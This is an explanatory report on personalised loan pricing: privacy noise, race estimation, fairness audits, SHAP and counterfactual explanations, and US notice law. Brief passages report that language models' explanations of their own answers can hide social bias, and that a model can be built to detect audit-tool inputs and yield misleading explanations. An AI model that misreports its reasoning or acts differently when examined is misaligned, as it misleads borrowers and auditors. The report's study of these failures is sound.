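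In the same simulation, customers' surplus rose as privacy weakened. The researchers attribute this to the seller being less able to discriminate on price. That explanation is hard to accept, because weaker privacy means less noise and a better demand model.

The designs above trust the seller with the raw data. Under local differential privacy, the seller receives only data that already contain noise, so even a thief who copied its database would learn little. In *Privacy-Preserving Personalized Revenue Management*, Lei, Miao and Momot (2023) conclude that a seller with enough past data can have some differential privacy almost "for free", because the noise loses it little revenue compared with ordinary estimation error. In an earlier working-paper version, they found that local privacy protected customers better but cost the firm much more. They tested their methods on the public file of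 US car-loan applications mentioned earlier, which Columbia University distributes.

In *Contextual Dynamic Pricing*, Zhao, Jiang and Yu (2024) used the same 208,085 applications to estimate in dollars how local privacy affects revenue, defined as the present value of the repayments minus the amount lent. They fitted a logistic demand model with five attributes, such as credit score and the competitor's rate, and treated it as the truth. They used it to simulate customers' responses while different algorithms learned to price the loans. Each customer's information reached the demand model only in noisy form.

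| Privacy level | Revenue lost | Loss per application |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | $2.3 million | $11 |
| ε = 4 | $7.0 million | $34 |
| ε = 2 | $10.1 million | $48 |
| ε = 1 | $15.6 million | $75 |
| ε = 1, but 10% of customers share raw data | $12.7 million | $61 |

Extra attributes also increase the loss more under local privacy. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with d attributes and T customers, the loss grows roughly as √(dT) without privacy and as d√T/ε with it, so using four times as many attributes doubles the loss in the first case and quadruples it in the second. The simulation ignores defaults. A real lender also could not work only with noisy data, because it has to check the applicant's income and credit report to underwrite the loan. Local privacy could therefore cover the demand model but not the whole application.

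*Differential Privacy in Personalized Pricing with Nonparametric Demand Models* (Chen, Miao and Wang, 2021) tested pricing methods that assume no particular shape for demand. With 62,500 simulated customers, the loss was 1.8% of revenue without privacy protection. With protection at ε = 1, it was 21.0% when the seller held the raw data and 14.3% under local privacy. The loss was larger when the seller held the raw data because that algorithm added 16 times as much noise to cover its repeated releases of running totals.

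In that simulated market, the best single price was the midpoint of the allowed range. By the researchers' demand formula, charging everyone that price would have lost about 5.7%, less than either private algorithm lost even with ε = 10. A small lender that wanted strong privacy might do better to stop personalising its margins.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

The US bar on asking applicants about race outside mortgage lending has an exception for a lender testing its own compliance. To check prices on loans without such data, lenders and regulators have often relied on Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, according to census data, and updates it using where the applicant lives:

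P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. If an applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population, the probability that the applicant is Black rises to 67%. If the area's shares were swapped, it would fall to 18%. Estimating race from surname and area works poorly for people whose surnames are common in several racial groups and for people who live in areas where few others share their race. The method also assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each racial group.

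These errors can bias a measured price gap in either direction. Suppose BISG correctly gives 100 of a lender's borrowers an 80% chance of being Black and another 100 a 20% chance. In the first case, the lender charges Black borrowers 0.7 percentage points more wherever they live. In the second, it charges everyone in the 80% group 0.7 points more, whatever their race. An auditor could estimate the gap by assigning each borrower to the likelier race, by counting each borrower partly in both racial groups according to the probabilities, or by fitting a line relating rates to the probability of being Black.

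| Who pays the extra 0.7 points | True Black–white gap | Likelier race | Partial counting | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black borrowers everywhere | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Everyone in the first group of 100 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 1.17 |

Each method gives the wrong result in at least one case, and an auditor with only names, addresses and rates cannot tell which case applies. Coots and colleagues also estimated race from names and addresses, so the gaps they measured could be too large if prices depended on neighbourhood rather than race.

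European lenders can test prices by sex and age, which are not special categories of data, but need an exception to process data on ethnicity. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems, including credit scoring, use special-category data to find and correct bias if no other data would suffice, but they must delete it afterwards. UK law allows firms to process ethnicity data to monitor equal treatment, but not to make decisions about particular people.

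### Small groups lose more from noise

Shaham and colleagues report that some researchers see privacy and fairness as competing goals, while others find that they can go together. Much depends on how many people from each group are in the data. In the earlier example, noise that barely affected 5,000 borrowers could add two percentage points to the rate of a group of 50, and the small groups are often made up of minority borrowers.

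In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) trained models on variants of six widely used datasets, including a German credit file with 1,000 records. They trained them with and without differential privacy and with five fairness methods, including reweighing, then measured how well membership inference attacks worked on each group. Differential privacy reliably made the attacks less successful. Accuracy stayed acceptable for some groups, but predictions for others, often the underrepresented ones, became little better than guesses. In a pricing model, low-risk borrowers in those groups would overpay, as people with little credit history do.

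Privacy noise could also affect the margin. Chen, Hu and colleagues argue in *Data Privacy in Pricing* that privacy protection makes demand estimates uncertain and that correcting the resulting bias can increase the risk of very large pricing errors. They warn that strict privacy laws could affect groups of customers differently.

Fairness corrections can weaken privacy in turn. A model that must predict equally well for a small group may have to fit that group's few records more closely, which makes it easier to detect that they were in the training data. Chang and Shokri found that fairness constraints made this kind of attack, called membership inference, more successful, especially against disadvantaged groups. Suleymanov and colleagues later reused the attack and found that the effect depended on the type of model, the size of the group and the fairness method, and that some corrections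 did not increase the risk. A lender therefore has to run such attacks on its own model to learn how a correction affects each group's privacy.

### Testing prices without giving the lender the data

A third party, such as a regulator or a university, could hold data on borrowers' race, match it to the lender's list of rates and return only averages for each group. But even aggregate answers can reveal an individual's race. If the lender asks how many of 100 borrowers are Black and then asks about 99 of them, answers of 40 and 39 reveal that the person left out is Black. The third party can prevent this by adding noise to its answers or refusing questions about overlapping groups.

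With secret sharing, no single party needs to hold the data. Suppose a regulator and a civil rights group run the audit together. Each borrower records 1 if they are Black and 0 if they are not, then splits that number into two random numbers that add up to it.

1. One borrower, who is Black and pays 9%, sends 5 to the regulator and −4 to the civil rights group.
2. Another, who is white and pays 7%, sends 3 and −3.
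3. Both auditors receive the list of rates, without names. The regulator calculates 9 × 5 + 7 × 3 = 66, and the civil rights group calculates 9 × (−4) + 7 × (−3) = −57.
4. They publish both totals, which add up to 9, the sum of the rates that Black borrowers pay. Adding up the shares in the same way gives the number of Black borrowers, which is 1.

With thousands of borrowers, this method gives the average rate for each group without either auditor learning anyone's race. The protection fails if the two auditors pool their shares. The result will be wrong if many borrowers refuse to answer or lie, particularly if those borrowers pay unusual rates.

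Adding noise to the protected attribute is simpler. *When Fairness Meets Privacy* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule under which the borrower's phone or computer reports the wrong group with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). With ε = 1, 27% of the labels are wrong, so a single report doesn't prove which group a borrower belongs to. Unlike BISG's errors, these are random and occur at a known rate, so an auditor can correct for them. With two groups of equal size, a true price gap of 0.70 points appears as 0.32, and the auditor can recover the true gap by dividing by 0.46.

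This correction also magnifies chance variation, so the auditor needs 4.7 times as many borrowers for the same precision. If rates have a standard deviation of 6 points and the auditor wants a 0.7-point gap to be three standard errors from zero, the auditor needs about 2,600 borrowers with true labels but about 12,400 with noisy ones. A large lender can easily supply that many, but a small one may not be able to.

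Noisy labels are less useful for reducing gaps between groups than for measuring them. Chen, Liang and colleagues trained models on two standard test datasets, one on incomes and one on criminal reoffending, with varying amounts of noise in the protected attribute. The more noise they added, the less adversarial debiasing narrowed the gaps. They reduced the problem by using a small set of true labels to learn to correct the noisy ones. In their main experiments 20% of the labels were true, but they report that the method still helped with as few as 0.02%. A lender could get true labels from volunteers, although people who volunteer their race may differ from those who do not.

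## How can a lender explain a rate that a model set?

A lender can explain a rate by comparing it with a lower one and working out how much of the difference comes from risk, cost and margin. Software can do this reasonably well for the risk part, but the reasons it gives depend on whom the lender compares the applicant with. Even accurate reasons may not help the applicant get a better rate, and a list of risk factors leaves out the margin. Nearly all published tests of such explanations cover refusals or estimates of default, and nobody seems to have tested explanations of interest rates.

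### Why a rate needs a comparison

A lender can explain a refusal by comparing the applicant with people who just passed the cut-off. A rate has no cut-off, so someone charged 9.35% could ask why they did not get 8.17%, the lowest advertised rate, or the rate a friend got. The true answer may be different for each question.

A rate covers costs and margin as well as risk, but an explanation of the default model accounts only for the risk, which makes up 1.33 points of applicant B's 9.35% rate. US lenders have long had to give reasons for refusing credit, so developers designed most explanation tools for refusals.

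### A rate model small enough to read

The invented one-year loan and the logistic formula from earlier give a model that a lender can explain by hand. These are the break-even rates for applicants who earn $80,000.

| Share of card limits used | No missed payment last year | Missed a payment last year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6.02% | 7.28% |
| 60% | 6.61% | 8.58% |
| 90% | 7.52% | 10.61% |

Suppose an applicant is charged 10.61% because they use 90% of their card limits and have missed a payment. The lender could explain the rate by showing them the table. FinRegLab's *AI FAQS* calls a model interpretable if its structure lets people follow it. Developers can keep a larger model readable by using few attributes or by limiting how many can interact, but the model may then miss useful patterns.

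Choosing a simpler model that is easier to explain can substantially reduce accuracy. On 32,581 public loan records, Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, measured an AUC of 0.866 for logistic regression and 0.940 for a random forest. They did not test a tree-based model with limited interactions, which might have closed part of the gap. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), people in the industry were still debating whether to constrain models in advance or explain complex ones afterwards.

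### Splitting the rate with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For a loan, they divide the gap between the applicant's rate and someone else's among the applicant's attributes. For example, the lender could compare the applicant with a person who uses 30% of their card limits, has missed no payments and pays 6.02%.

1. Change card use first. The rate rises by 1.50 points, and adding the missed payment raises it by another 3.09.
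2. Start again and add the missed payment first. The rate rises by 1.26 points, and changing card use raises it by another 3.33.
3. Average the two results for each attribute. Card use accounts for 2.4 points and the missed payment for 2.2, which add up to the whole gap of 4.6.

The order matters because each attribute adds more to the rate when the other is already bad. Two attributes require calculating four rates, but 20 would require about a million, and hundreds would require more than any computer could calculate. SHAP, the most popular software for this, therefore relies on approximations and shortcuts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, warns that the results can mislead when attributes are correlated. Changing one attribute at a time can produce combinations that no real applicant could have, such as having paid 60 days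 late but never 30 days late.

LIME, another common tool, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record, runs them through the model and fits a simple, usually linear formula to the results.

### What would lower the rate by a point?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result. For the applicant to get a rate of 9.61% instead of 10.61%, the estimated probability of default would have to fall from 7.9% to 6.6%. Cutting card use from 90% to 77% would be enough, as would earning about $9,800 more. The applicant cannot undo the missed payment, but it stops counting after a year, and the rate would then be 7.52% if nothing else changed.

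Telling applicants which changes would lower their rate is more useful than listing how much each attribute contributed to it, but this describes how the model behaves rather than what will happen to the applicant. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, point out that someone who is told to reduce card balances may take out a personal loan to do so. The loan changes other attributes, so the rate may hardly fall.

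### The comparison group changes the reasons

If the lender compares the same applicant with someone who uses 60% of their card limits instead of 30%, the missed payment accounts for 2.5 points and card use for 1.5. The missed payment then becomes the main reason for the high rate, although neither the applicant nor the model has changed.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the main reason for a refusal changes with the group the applicant is compared to. They trained a gradient-boosted model on simulated credit records and explained its refusals in two ways. One compared each refused applicant with a broad sample of people who had just passed the cut-off, and the other with only the people in that range whom the model treated most like the applicant. The main reason differed for 32% of the refused applicants.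 It changed for only about 7% when the researchers replaced the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data, so the choice of comparison mattered far more than the model's errors.

In their most striking case, which they picked for its size, an applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of their card limits. The broad sample also used 53% on average but had far fewer serious late payments, so late payment was the main reason. The closer matches had all paid late but used only 27% of their limits, so the main reason became card debt.

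*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues for explaining a refusal by comparing the applicant with someone close to the approval line, because the applicant wants to know where they fell short. A lender that prices in bands could likewise compare an applicant with the next cheaper band, which would show what stands between the applicant and a better rate. A comparison with the cheapest band may highlight gaps that the applicant has no realistic chance of closing.

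### From contributions to reason codes

A reason code is a short standard statement of a factor that counted against an applicant, such as "length of employment". Lenders usually use software to produce the codes, in steps like these.

1. Calculate how much each attribute contributed, compared with the chosen group.
2. Drop the attributes that helped the applicant.
3. Add up the contributions of related attributes.
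4. Rank the totals and keep the largest, usually no more than four.
5. Print the standard code for each.

Grouping related attributes can change which reason ranks first. Suppose that low income adds 0.9 points to a rate, and payments made 30, 60 and 90 days late add 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Low income ranks first if the lender treats each attribute separately, but late payments rank first, with a total of 1.2 points, if it groups them. Blattner and colleagues note that compressing hundreds of attributes into four codes loses more information than compressing ten. The codes also leave out the amounts. The applicant with the 10.61% rate would learn that card use and a missed payment counted against them, but not that reducing card use to 77% would lower the rate by a point.

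A lender's reasons for refusing a loan can be accurate but useless to the applicant. Shanklin and colleagues show this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) for a method that compares a refused applicant with a chosen reference applicant. Suppose that a short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds of default (z in the logistic formula), but only when they occur together. A late payment adds 3, and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally between card use and credit history, so a lender that states two reasons would list the late payment and the recent applications. Yet lowering card use alone would remove the full 4. If the card balance were a credit bureau's mistake, the stated reasons would not prompt the applicant to check it.

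An input that summarizes others can also hide the underlying cause. Pratama and Tseng's best model relied heavily on the lender's loan grade, and past defaults ranked sixteenth of 17 inputs because the grade already reflected them. They warn that a notice omitting past defaults could describe the model accurately but still be misleading about the decision.

### Why risk factors cannot explain the gap between A and B

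| Part of the rate | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and running costs | 5.00 points | 5.00 points |
| Expected defaults | 1.33 points | 1.33 points |
| Margin | 1.84 points | 3.02 points |
| Rate | 8.17% | 9.35% |

A and B have the same probability of default, so no list of risk factors can explain why B pays 1.18 points more. If their credit records are identical, a tool that explains the default model will produce the same reasons for both.

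To explain the gap, the lender has to apply the same methods to its bid-response function. Suppose B differs from A only in that B has been a customer for twenty years and did not come through a comparison website. Shapley values would divide the 1.18 points between those two facts. B's rate is higher because the lender expects B not to shop around, and the most useful counterfactual is to apply through a comparison website. Standard codes do not cover this reason. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) quotes examples from the US sample form, including "unable to verify income" and "bankruptcy", all of which concern income, employment or credit history.

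The omission is harder to spot when risk also differs. Someone with an 8% probability of default who responds to prices as B does would pay 12.83%, 4.7 points more than A. Risk accounts for about 3.5 of those points and price sensitivity for 1.2. If four risk factors contributed equally, each would add 0.9 points, so price sensitivity should be listed first. A lender that explains only its default model would give four true reasons but omit the largest, price sensitivity, which costs the borrower $117 a year.

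### Testing whether the reasons match the model

Blattner and colleagues, working with FinRegLab, ran the most thorough public test of tools that explain credit models' decisions. They trained a logistic regression, a small neural network, a gradient-boosted model and a large neural network on US credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They then took 3,000 applicants whose estimated probability of default exceeded 10% and treated them as refused. For every refusal, each of five technology companies named the four attributes that best explained it, and the researchers did the same with open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

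The nearest-neighbour test checked whether the model would accept another applicant with similar values on the four attributes. If it would, the four attributes did not explain the refusal. The perturbation test changed the refused applicant's values on the four attributes, generally for the better, and checked whether the model would accept the applicant. The table combines the results for the two complex models, which used hundreds of attributes.

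| How the four attributes were picked | Similar applicants accepted, complex models (lower is better) | Refusals reversed, complex models (higher is better) | Similar applicants accepted, logistic regression | Refusals reversed, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, attributes that raised risk most | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| At random | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

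On complex models, SHAP did well and LIME was little better than picking at random. Some versions of SHAP did worse than others. They ranked attributes by the size of their effect in either direction, so the results could include one that had helped the applicant. Pairs of tools that used the better version still agreed on only 1.8 of the four attributes on average, or about 2.3 after the researchers merged related ones.

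For logistic regression, LIME looks worse than SHAP on one of the two tests and better on the other. Shanklin and colleagues explain how this can happen by proving that three standard measures of an explanation's faithfulness to a model can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, because each measures something different. A lender could therefore choose the measure that makes its own tool look best.

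The companies also looked for changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For logistic regression, they suggested eight changes on average, which worked for 80% of applicants. For the gradient-boosted model, they suggested 62, which worked for only 36%, and a quarter of the changes were outside the range the researchers had seen people achieve in a year.

These results are less discouraging for prices than for refusals. Improving the four attributes that SHAP picked lowered the estimated probability of default by about 4 percentage points in the complex models, usually too little to reverse a refusal. But on the invented loan, lowering that probability from 16% to 12% would cut the break-even rate from 17.38% to 13.86%. The study did not test the effect on prices. It also could not test reason codes, because the credit bureau required many of the attributes' names to be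 hidden from the companies.

A lender could easily test an explanation of a rate by changing the attribute it had named, recalculating the rate and checking whether the fall matched the explanation. It would first have to decide what counts as a match. In the small model, cutting card use to 30% lowers the rate by 3.33 points, but the Shapley value for card use is 2.4, because Shapley values divide the joint effect among the attributes and the test does not.

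### Explanations written by language models

SHAP and LIME produce numbers, so some developers have a large language model turn the numbers into a written explanation. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with a small model, Microsoft's phi-2, and told it to use only the factors supplied. In the case they checked, a 34-year-old earning $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000, and the system estimated a 94% probability of default. The explanation attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a business, although all three had lowered the risk according to the numbers. It omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor.

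*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports how often language models correctly stated whether a factor had helped or hurt, using four datasets that include German credit records. The two smallest models were right only 71% to 76% of the time. They often went wrong when a fact sounded bad but had counted in the applicant's favour, such as having no checking account. Larger models did much better. The smaller models' accuracy sometimes differed between social groups, but the researchers found no such gaps for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1.

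Pratama and Tseng recommend automatically checking that the finished text mentions only the factors supplied, gives the right direction for each, and includes the largest one. These checks would have caught their error, and a lender could send a standard template whenever a text failed.

An explanation of a refusal can be true and still not help the person reverse it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested 20 language models' explanations of refusals under rules for public benefits and computer access. In one example, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, and either fact alone disqualified them. The model mentioned only the assets, so a family that spent them down would be refused again. When several rules applied, the share of explanations that gave the person a way to reverse the decision ranged from 23% to 99% across models,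 and the strongest commercial models scored at least 92%. Checking whether the stated reasons were true was almost no help in finding the failures, but asking a strong model whether acting on the explanation would work did find them.

The same problem could arise with loan prices. If a lender puts anyone with a recent missed payment or card use above 80% of their limit in its most expensive band, an applicant with both would stay in that band after fixing only one.

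A lender would have a different problem if the language model set the rate itself, as in Bowen and colleagues' experiments, and then had to explain it, because the explanation could hide the influence of social bias. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) found cases of this in models' explanations of their own answers.

### Can a lender manipulate its explanations?

A lender can change the stated reasons without changing any rate, either by choosing a different comparison group or by reorganising its data. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that routine choices, such as how to encode categories, alter the contributions that SHAP reports. Suppose the lender in the small rate model splits the missed payment into two columns, each with half the weight. Card use still accounts for about 2.4 points, but each column now accounts for only 1.1, so the missed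 payment could drop off a short list of reasons.

SHAP and LIME both test a model on artificial records, and Pratama and Tseng cite research showing that a model can be designed to exploit this so that the tools give misleading explanations. Such a model could price real applicants one way and artificial ones another.

Lenders can make manipulation harder by fixing the comparison group and how attributes are grouped before seeing any results. A regulator with access to the model can repeat the calculation with its own settings, or change real applicants' records one attribute at a time and compare the rates. None of this shows that lenders manipulate their explanations. But a lender could pick convenient settings without meaning to mislead, and an applicant could not distinguish this from deliberate manipulation.

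### Do explanations leak private information?

An explanation can reveal a fact that the rate alone would hide. In the earlier example, the former partner could not tell whether the applicant had missed a payment because they did not know the margin. If they read a letter that gave late payments as a reason for the rate, they would know that the applicant had.

Precise explanations can also reveal the model's formula. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that cutting card use from 90% to 77% would lower the rate from 10.61% to 9.61%. Anyone who knows the break-even formula can convert the two rates into probabilities of default of 7.9% and 6.6%. Their log-odds differ by about 0.2, and dividing that by 0.13, the change in card use, gives 1.5, the model's exact weight on that attribute. A few more explanations would reveal the rest of the formula, which would make it easier to work out private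 facts about other people from their rates.

An explanation could reveal whose records trained a model, as well as the model's formula. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) found in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that some explanations calculated directly from a neural network's internal workings helped attackers tell whether a record was in the training data. Nobody seems to have measured this for loan notices. Reason codes without numbers should reveal much less, but they are the least useful kind of explanation. A lender could give detailed counterfactuals only to applicants who have proved their identity, and limit how many each person can request.

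### Do explanations help applicants game the model?

An applicant who learns that $9,800 more income would lower their rate by one percentage point might overstate their income. If the true break-even rate is 10.61% and the lender charges 9.61%, it loses about $92 on the $10,000 loan. An applicant could also pay down a credit card just before applying and borrow the money again afterwards.

How easily borrowers can game their rates depends largely on whether the lender checks the attribute. It can verify income from payslips or bank data, and applicants cannot easily alter late payments on a credit report. Card use is harder to judge, because the lender sees the balance on only one day and the model learned from people who were not trying to influence their rates. Paying down a card for good may reduce the risk of default, in which case the borrower deserves the lower rate. Using the average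 balance over several months would make a brief repayment less effective. There seem to be no published measurements of how much borrowers game loan prices after receiving an explanation.

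## What must a lender in the United States explain and justify?

A US lender has to give specific reasons when it refuses a loan, but usually not when it charges a high rate and the borrower accepts. No lender may charge people more because of their race or sex. But since July 2026, the main federal credit regulation has not counted an unintended price gap between groups as discrimination. On most loans other than mortgages, a lender may therefore have to justify such a gap only under state law.

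### One applicant, three outcomes

Two federal laws require lenders to send notices to applicants. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give reasons for refusals and certain other unfavourable decisions, known as adverse action, and the CFPB sets out the details in Regulation B. The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers decisions that draw on a credit report, including decisions about price.

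Suppose an applicant earns $80,000, uses 90% of their card limits and missed a payment last year. The small rate model from earlier gives this applicant a break-even rate of 10.61%. The applicant asks an online lender for a one-year loan of $10,000. The lender may refuse the loan or offer it at 10.61%, and the applicant may accept or decline the offer.

If the lender refuses credit, it must send an adverse action notice within 30 days of receiving the completed application. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the written notice must state the decision, name the lender and the federal agency that oversees it, and include a standard statement that the law bars discrimination. It must also give the specific reasons or explain how to get them. An applicant who asks for the reasons within 60 days must receive them within 30 days.

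The reasons a lender gives must be the main ones, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" is not enough. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must match the factors the lender actually scored, and the lender must not leave out a main factor because its link to repayment looks odd. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

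A lender may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who just passed or for all applicants. It may use another method, such as Shapley values, if it produces substantially similar results. Because the comparison group can change the main reason, two lenders with the same model could lawfully give the same applicant different reasons.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the notice to include the name of the credit bureau, the credit score, the key factors that lowered the score, and the applicant's right to a free copy of the report. The key factors do not replace the lender's own reasons, because they explain the score and not the decision.

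The applicant's position is less clear if they turn down the 10.61% offer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a refusal to lend on substantially the requested terms is adverse action unless the applicant accepts a counteroffer. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* lists the interest rate among those terms. If the applicant asked for 8%, the 10.61% offer is a counteroffer. The lender must send the counteroffer's terms within 30 days, and an adverse action notice if the applicant has not accepted within 90 days. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a lender can combine the two notices.

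Many online forms ask for a loan amount and length but not a rate. A lender can then argue that it offered what the applicant requested and owes no explanation to someone who declines the offer. Applicants who leave after seeing only a provisional rate have an even weaker claim to an explanation, because the commentary generally treats a request for a provisional quote as an inquiry rather than an application unless the lender turns the person down.

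If the applicant accepts the 10.61%, the lender has not taken adverse action, even if the applicant had asked for 8%. Instead, the lender may have to send a risk-based pricing notice. The CFPB's *§ 1022.72 General requirements for risk-based pricing notices* requires one when a lender relies at least partly on a credit report and gives a consumer materially worse terms than the best terms a substantial proportion of its customers get.

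Lenders can compare customers' terms directly or use one of two shortcuts.

- **Score cut-off:** The lender finds the credit score that about 40% of its borrowers exceed and sends the notice to everyone below it. If the cut-off is 720, a borrower with a score of 700 gets a notice.
- **Price bands:** A lender with four or fewer bands sends the notice to everyone outside the cheapest one. A lender with five bands sends it to everyone outside the cheapest two.

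The lender must provide the notice after approving the loan and before the borrower is bound by it. The CFPB's *§ 1022.73 Content, form, and timing of risk-based pricing notices* requires the notice to disclose that the lender used a credit report to set the terms, and that people with better credit histories may have got better terms. The notice must also name the bureau that supplied the report, explain how to get a free report and dispute errors, and give the borrower's credit score with up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit enquiries.

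| What happens | Notice | Reasons the applicant gets |
|---|---|---|
| The lender refuses | Adverse action notice within 30 days | Main reasons for the refusal, at once or on request |
| The applicant asked for 8% and declines 10.61% | Counteroffer, then an adverse action notice, or both together | Main reasons for not offering 8%, at once or on request |
| The applicant named no rate and declines 10.61% | Probably no adverse action notice | Probably none for the rate |
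| The applicant accepts 10.61% | Risk-based pricing notice or a credit score disclosure | Factors behind the credit score, or none |

### Does an accepted loan bring any reasons for its price?

A borrower offered an expensive loan generally does not get specific reasons for its price. The factors listed in a risk-based pricing notice explain the credit score, not the rate. If the lender's model combines the score with income and bank transactions, the notice need not mention how they affected the rate.

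Many borrowers do not get the key factors behind their credit score. Under the CFPB's *§ 1022.74 Exceptions*, a lender can skip the pricing notice if it gives every applicant a credit score disclosure. For loans not secured on a home, this disclosure must include the score, its date and source, and how it compares with other people's, but it does not have to include the factors. The disclosure for mortgage applicants must include them. A lender can also skip the pricing notice for a borrower who applied for a specific rate and got it, such as someone who answered a mailed offer of 14%.

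The pricing notice also doesn't reveal a margin, such as the one that made B's rate higher than A's at the same risk. Suppose A and B have identical credit reports and the lender uses the score cut-off. Neither gets a notice if their scores are above it, and both get the same notice if their scores are below it. Either way, B does not learn about the extra 1.18 points.

Regulation B also does not require lenders to send notices if a comparison service sends one application to several lenders and the applicant accepts another lender's offer. Someone could therefore accept an expensive loan without learning why three cheaper lenders refused them.

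Under one provision of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, if a lender refuses credit or increases its cost because of information from an outside source other than a credit bureau, the consumer can ask in writing what kind of information it was. In 2007, the Supreme Court ruled that similar wording about insurance covers a first quote if the customer would have paid less had the insurer ignored the credit report. If courts read the credit provision the same way, a borrower could find out that data from a university had raised their rate, though not by how much. The provision does not cover a lender's own records, such as B's twenty years as a customer.

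Regulation B treats an unfavourable change to an existing account as adverse action, unless it affects all or nearly all accounts of that type. A bank that raises one customer's card rate because of that customer's own record may therefore have to give specific reasons, while a new customer who accepts the same rate gets none.

Applicants can sue over a missing or misleading adverse action notice, but courts have mostly read the Fair Credit Reporting Act as allowing only regulators to enforce its requirements for pricing notices.

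### What survived the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing people even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. A lender that cannot work out why its model refuses people therefore cannot lawfully use the model to refuse them.

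Many lenders use a sample form with a list of common reasons to tick. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB warned that ticking the nearest reason was not enough if the real one was something else. It also called for more detail when a lender relied on unusual data. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, for instance, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among dozens of documents that the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the law that the circulars interpreted. ECOA itself gives applicants a right to the reasons for an adverse action, and the 2026 amendments to Regulation B did not change the rules on adverse action notices.

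The 2022 circular added little to those rules. The commentary already requires reasons to accurately describe the factors a lender scored, with no exception for complex models, so a lender that cannot identify those factors cannot comply. Under Regulation B's guidance on sample forms, lenders should still not tick the closest reason if it is not the real one.

Lenders gained more from the end of the 2023 circular's demand for detail. The commentary lets them name a factor without explaining how it counted against the applicant, so a lender could now argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough. The applicant could reply that a phrase covering hundreds of shops does not identify the main reason. Without the circular, a court would have to decide who is right.

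Neither circular would have helped B. Both interpreted the rules on adverse action, and a borrower who accepts a loan has not suffered any.

### Disparate impact and the 2026 rule

Until July 2026, Regulation B allowed disparate impact claims under what it called the "effects test". If a neutral practice burdened a protected group, the lender had to show that the practice met a legitimate business need that could not reasonably be met as well in a less harmful way. This is why lenders searched for less discriminatory alternatives.

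The lender in the earlier example set margins by price sensitivity and so charged Group Y more on average than the equally risky Group X. If Y were a protected group, the old test could have required the lender to justify the gap. It is unclear whether extra profit from people who do not shop around would have counted as a legitimate need.

The CFPB removed the test in a final rule published on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now provides that ECOA does not bar neutral practices because of their effects. ECOA still bars neutral criteria that stand in for protected characteristics if the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people on that basis. A lender would therefore still break the law by choosing a postcode variable in order to charge Black borrowers more, but probably not if its model picked up the same pattern without the lender intending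 it.

A lender's intent is harder to judge once the lender knows that its prices differ between groups. If its own tests show that a variable raises rates mainly for women and it keeps the variable because it is profitable, an applicant might argue that the lender meant to charge women more. The lender would reply that it wanted only the profit. The rule may therefore discourage testing, since a lender that never measures its prices by group leaves less evidence of what it knew.

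The CFPB's main argument is about the statute's wording. ECOA bars discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, but it has no phrase about the effects of a practice. The Supreme Court relied on such phrases when it allowed disparate-impact claims in employment law ("otherwise adversely affect") and housing law ("otherwise make unavailable"). The agency concluded that matching the regulation to the statute mattered more than people's reliance on the old rule. An executive order of April 2025 had told federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

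*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, by the National Consumer Law Center, argues against the rule. The effects test had been in Regulation B since 1977. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments to ECOA endorsed the Supreme Court's approach in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law. In 1994, federal agencies jointly accepted that the test applied to credit. Congress has amended ECOA several times since without rejecting the test.

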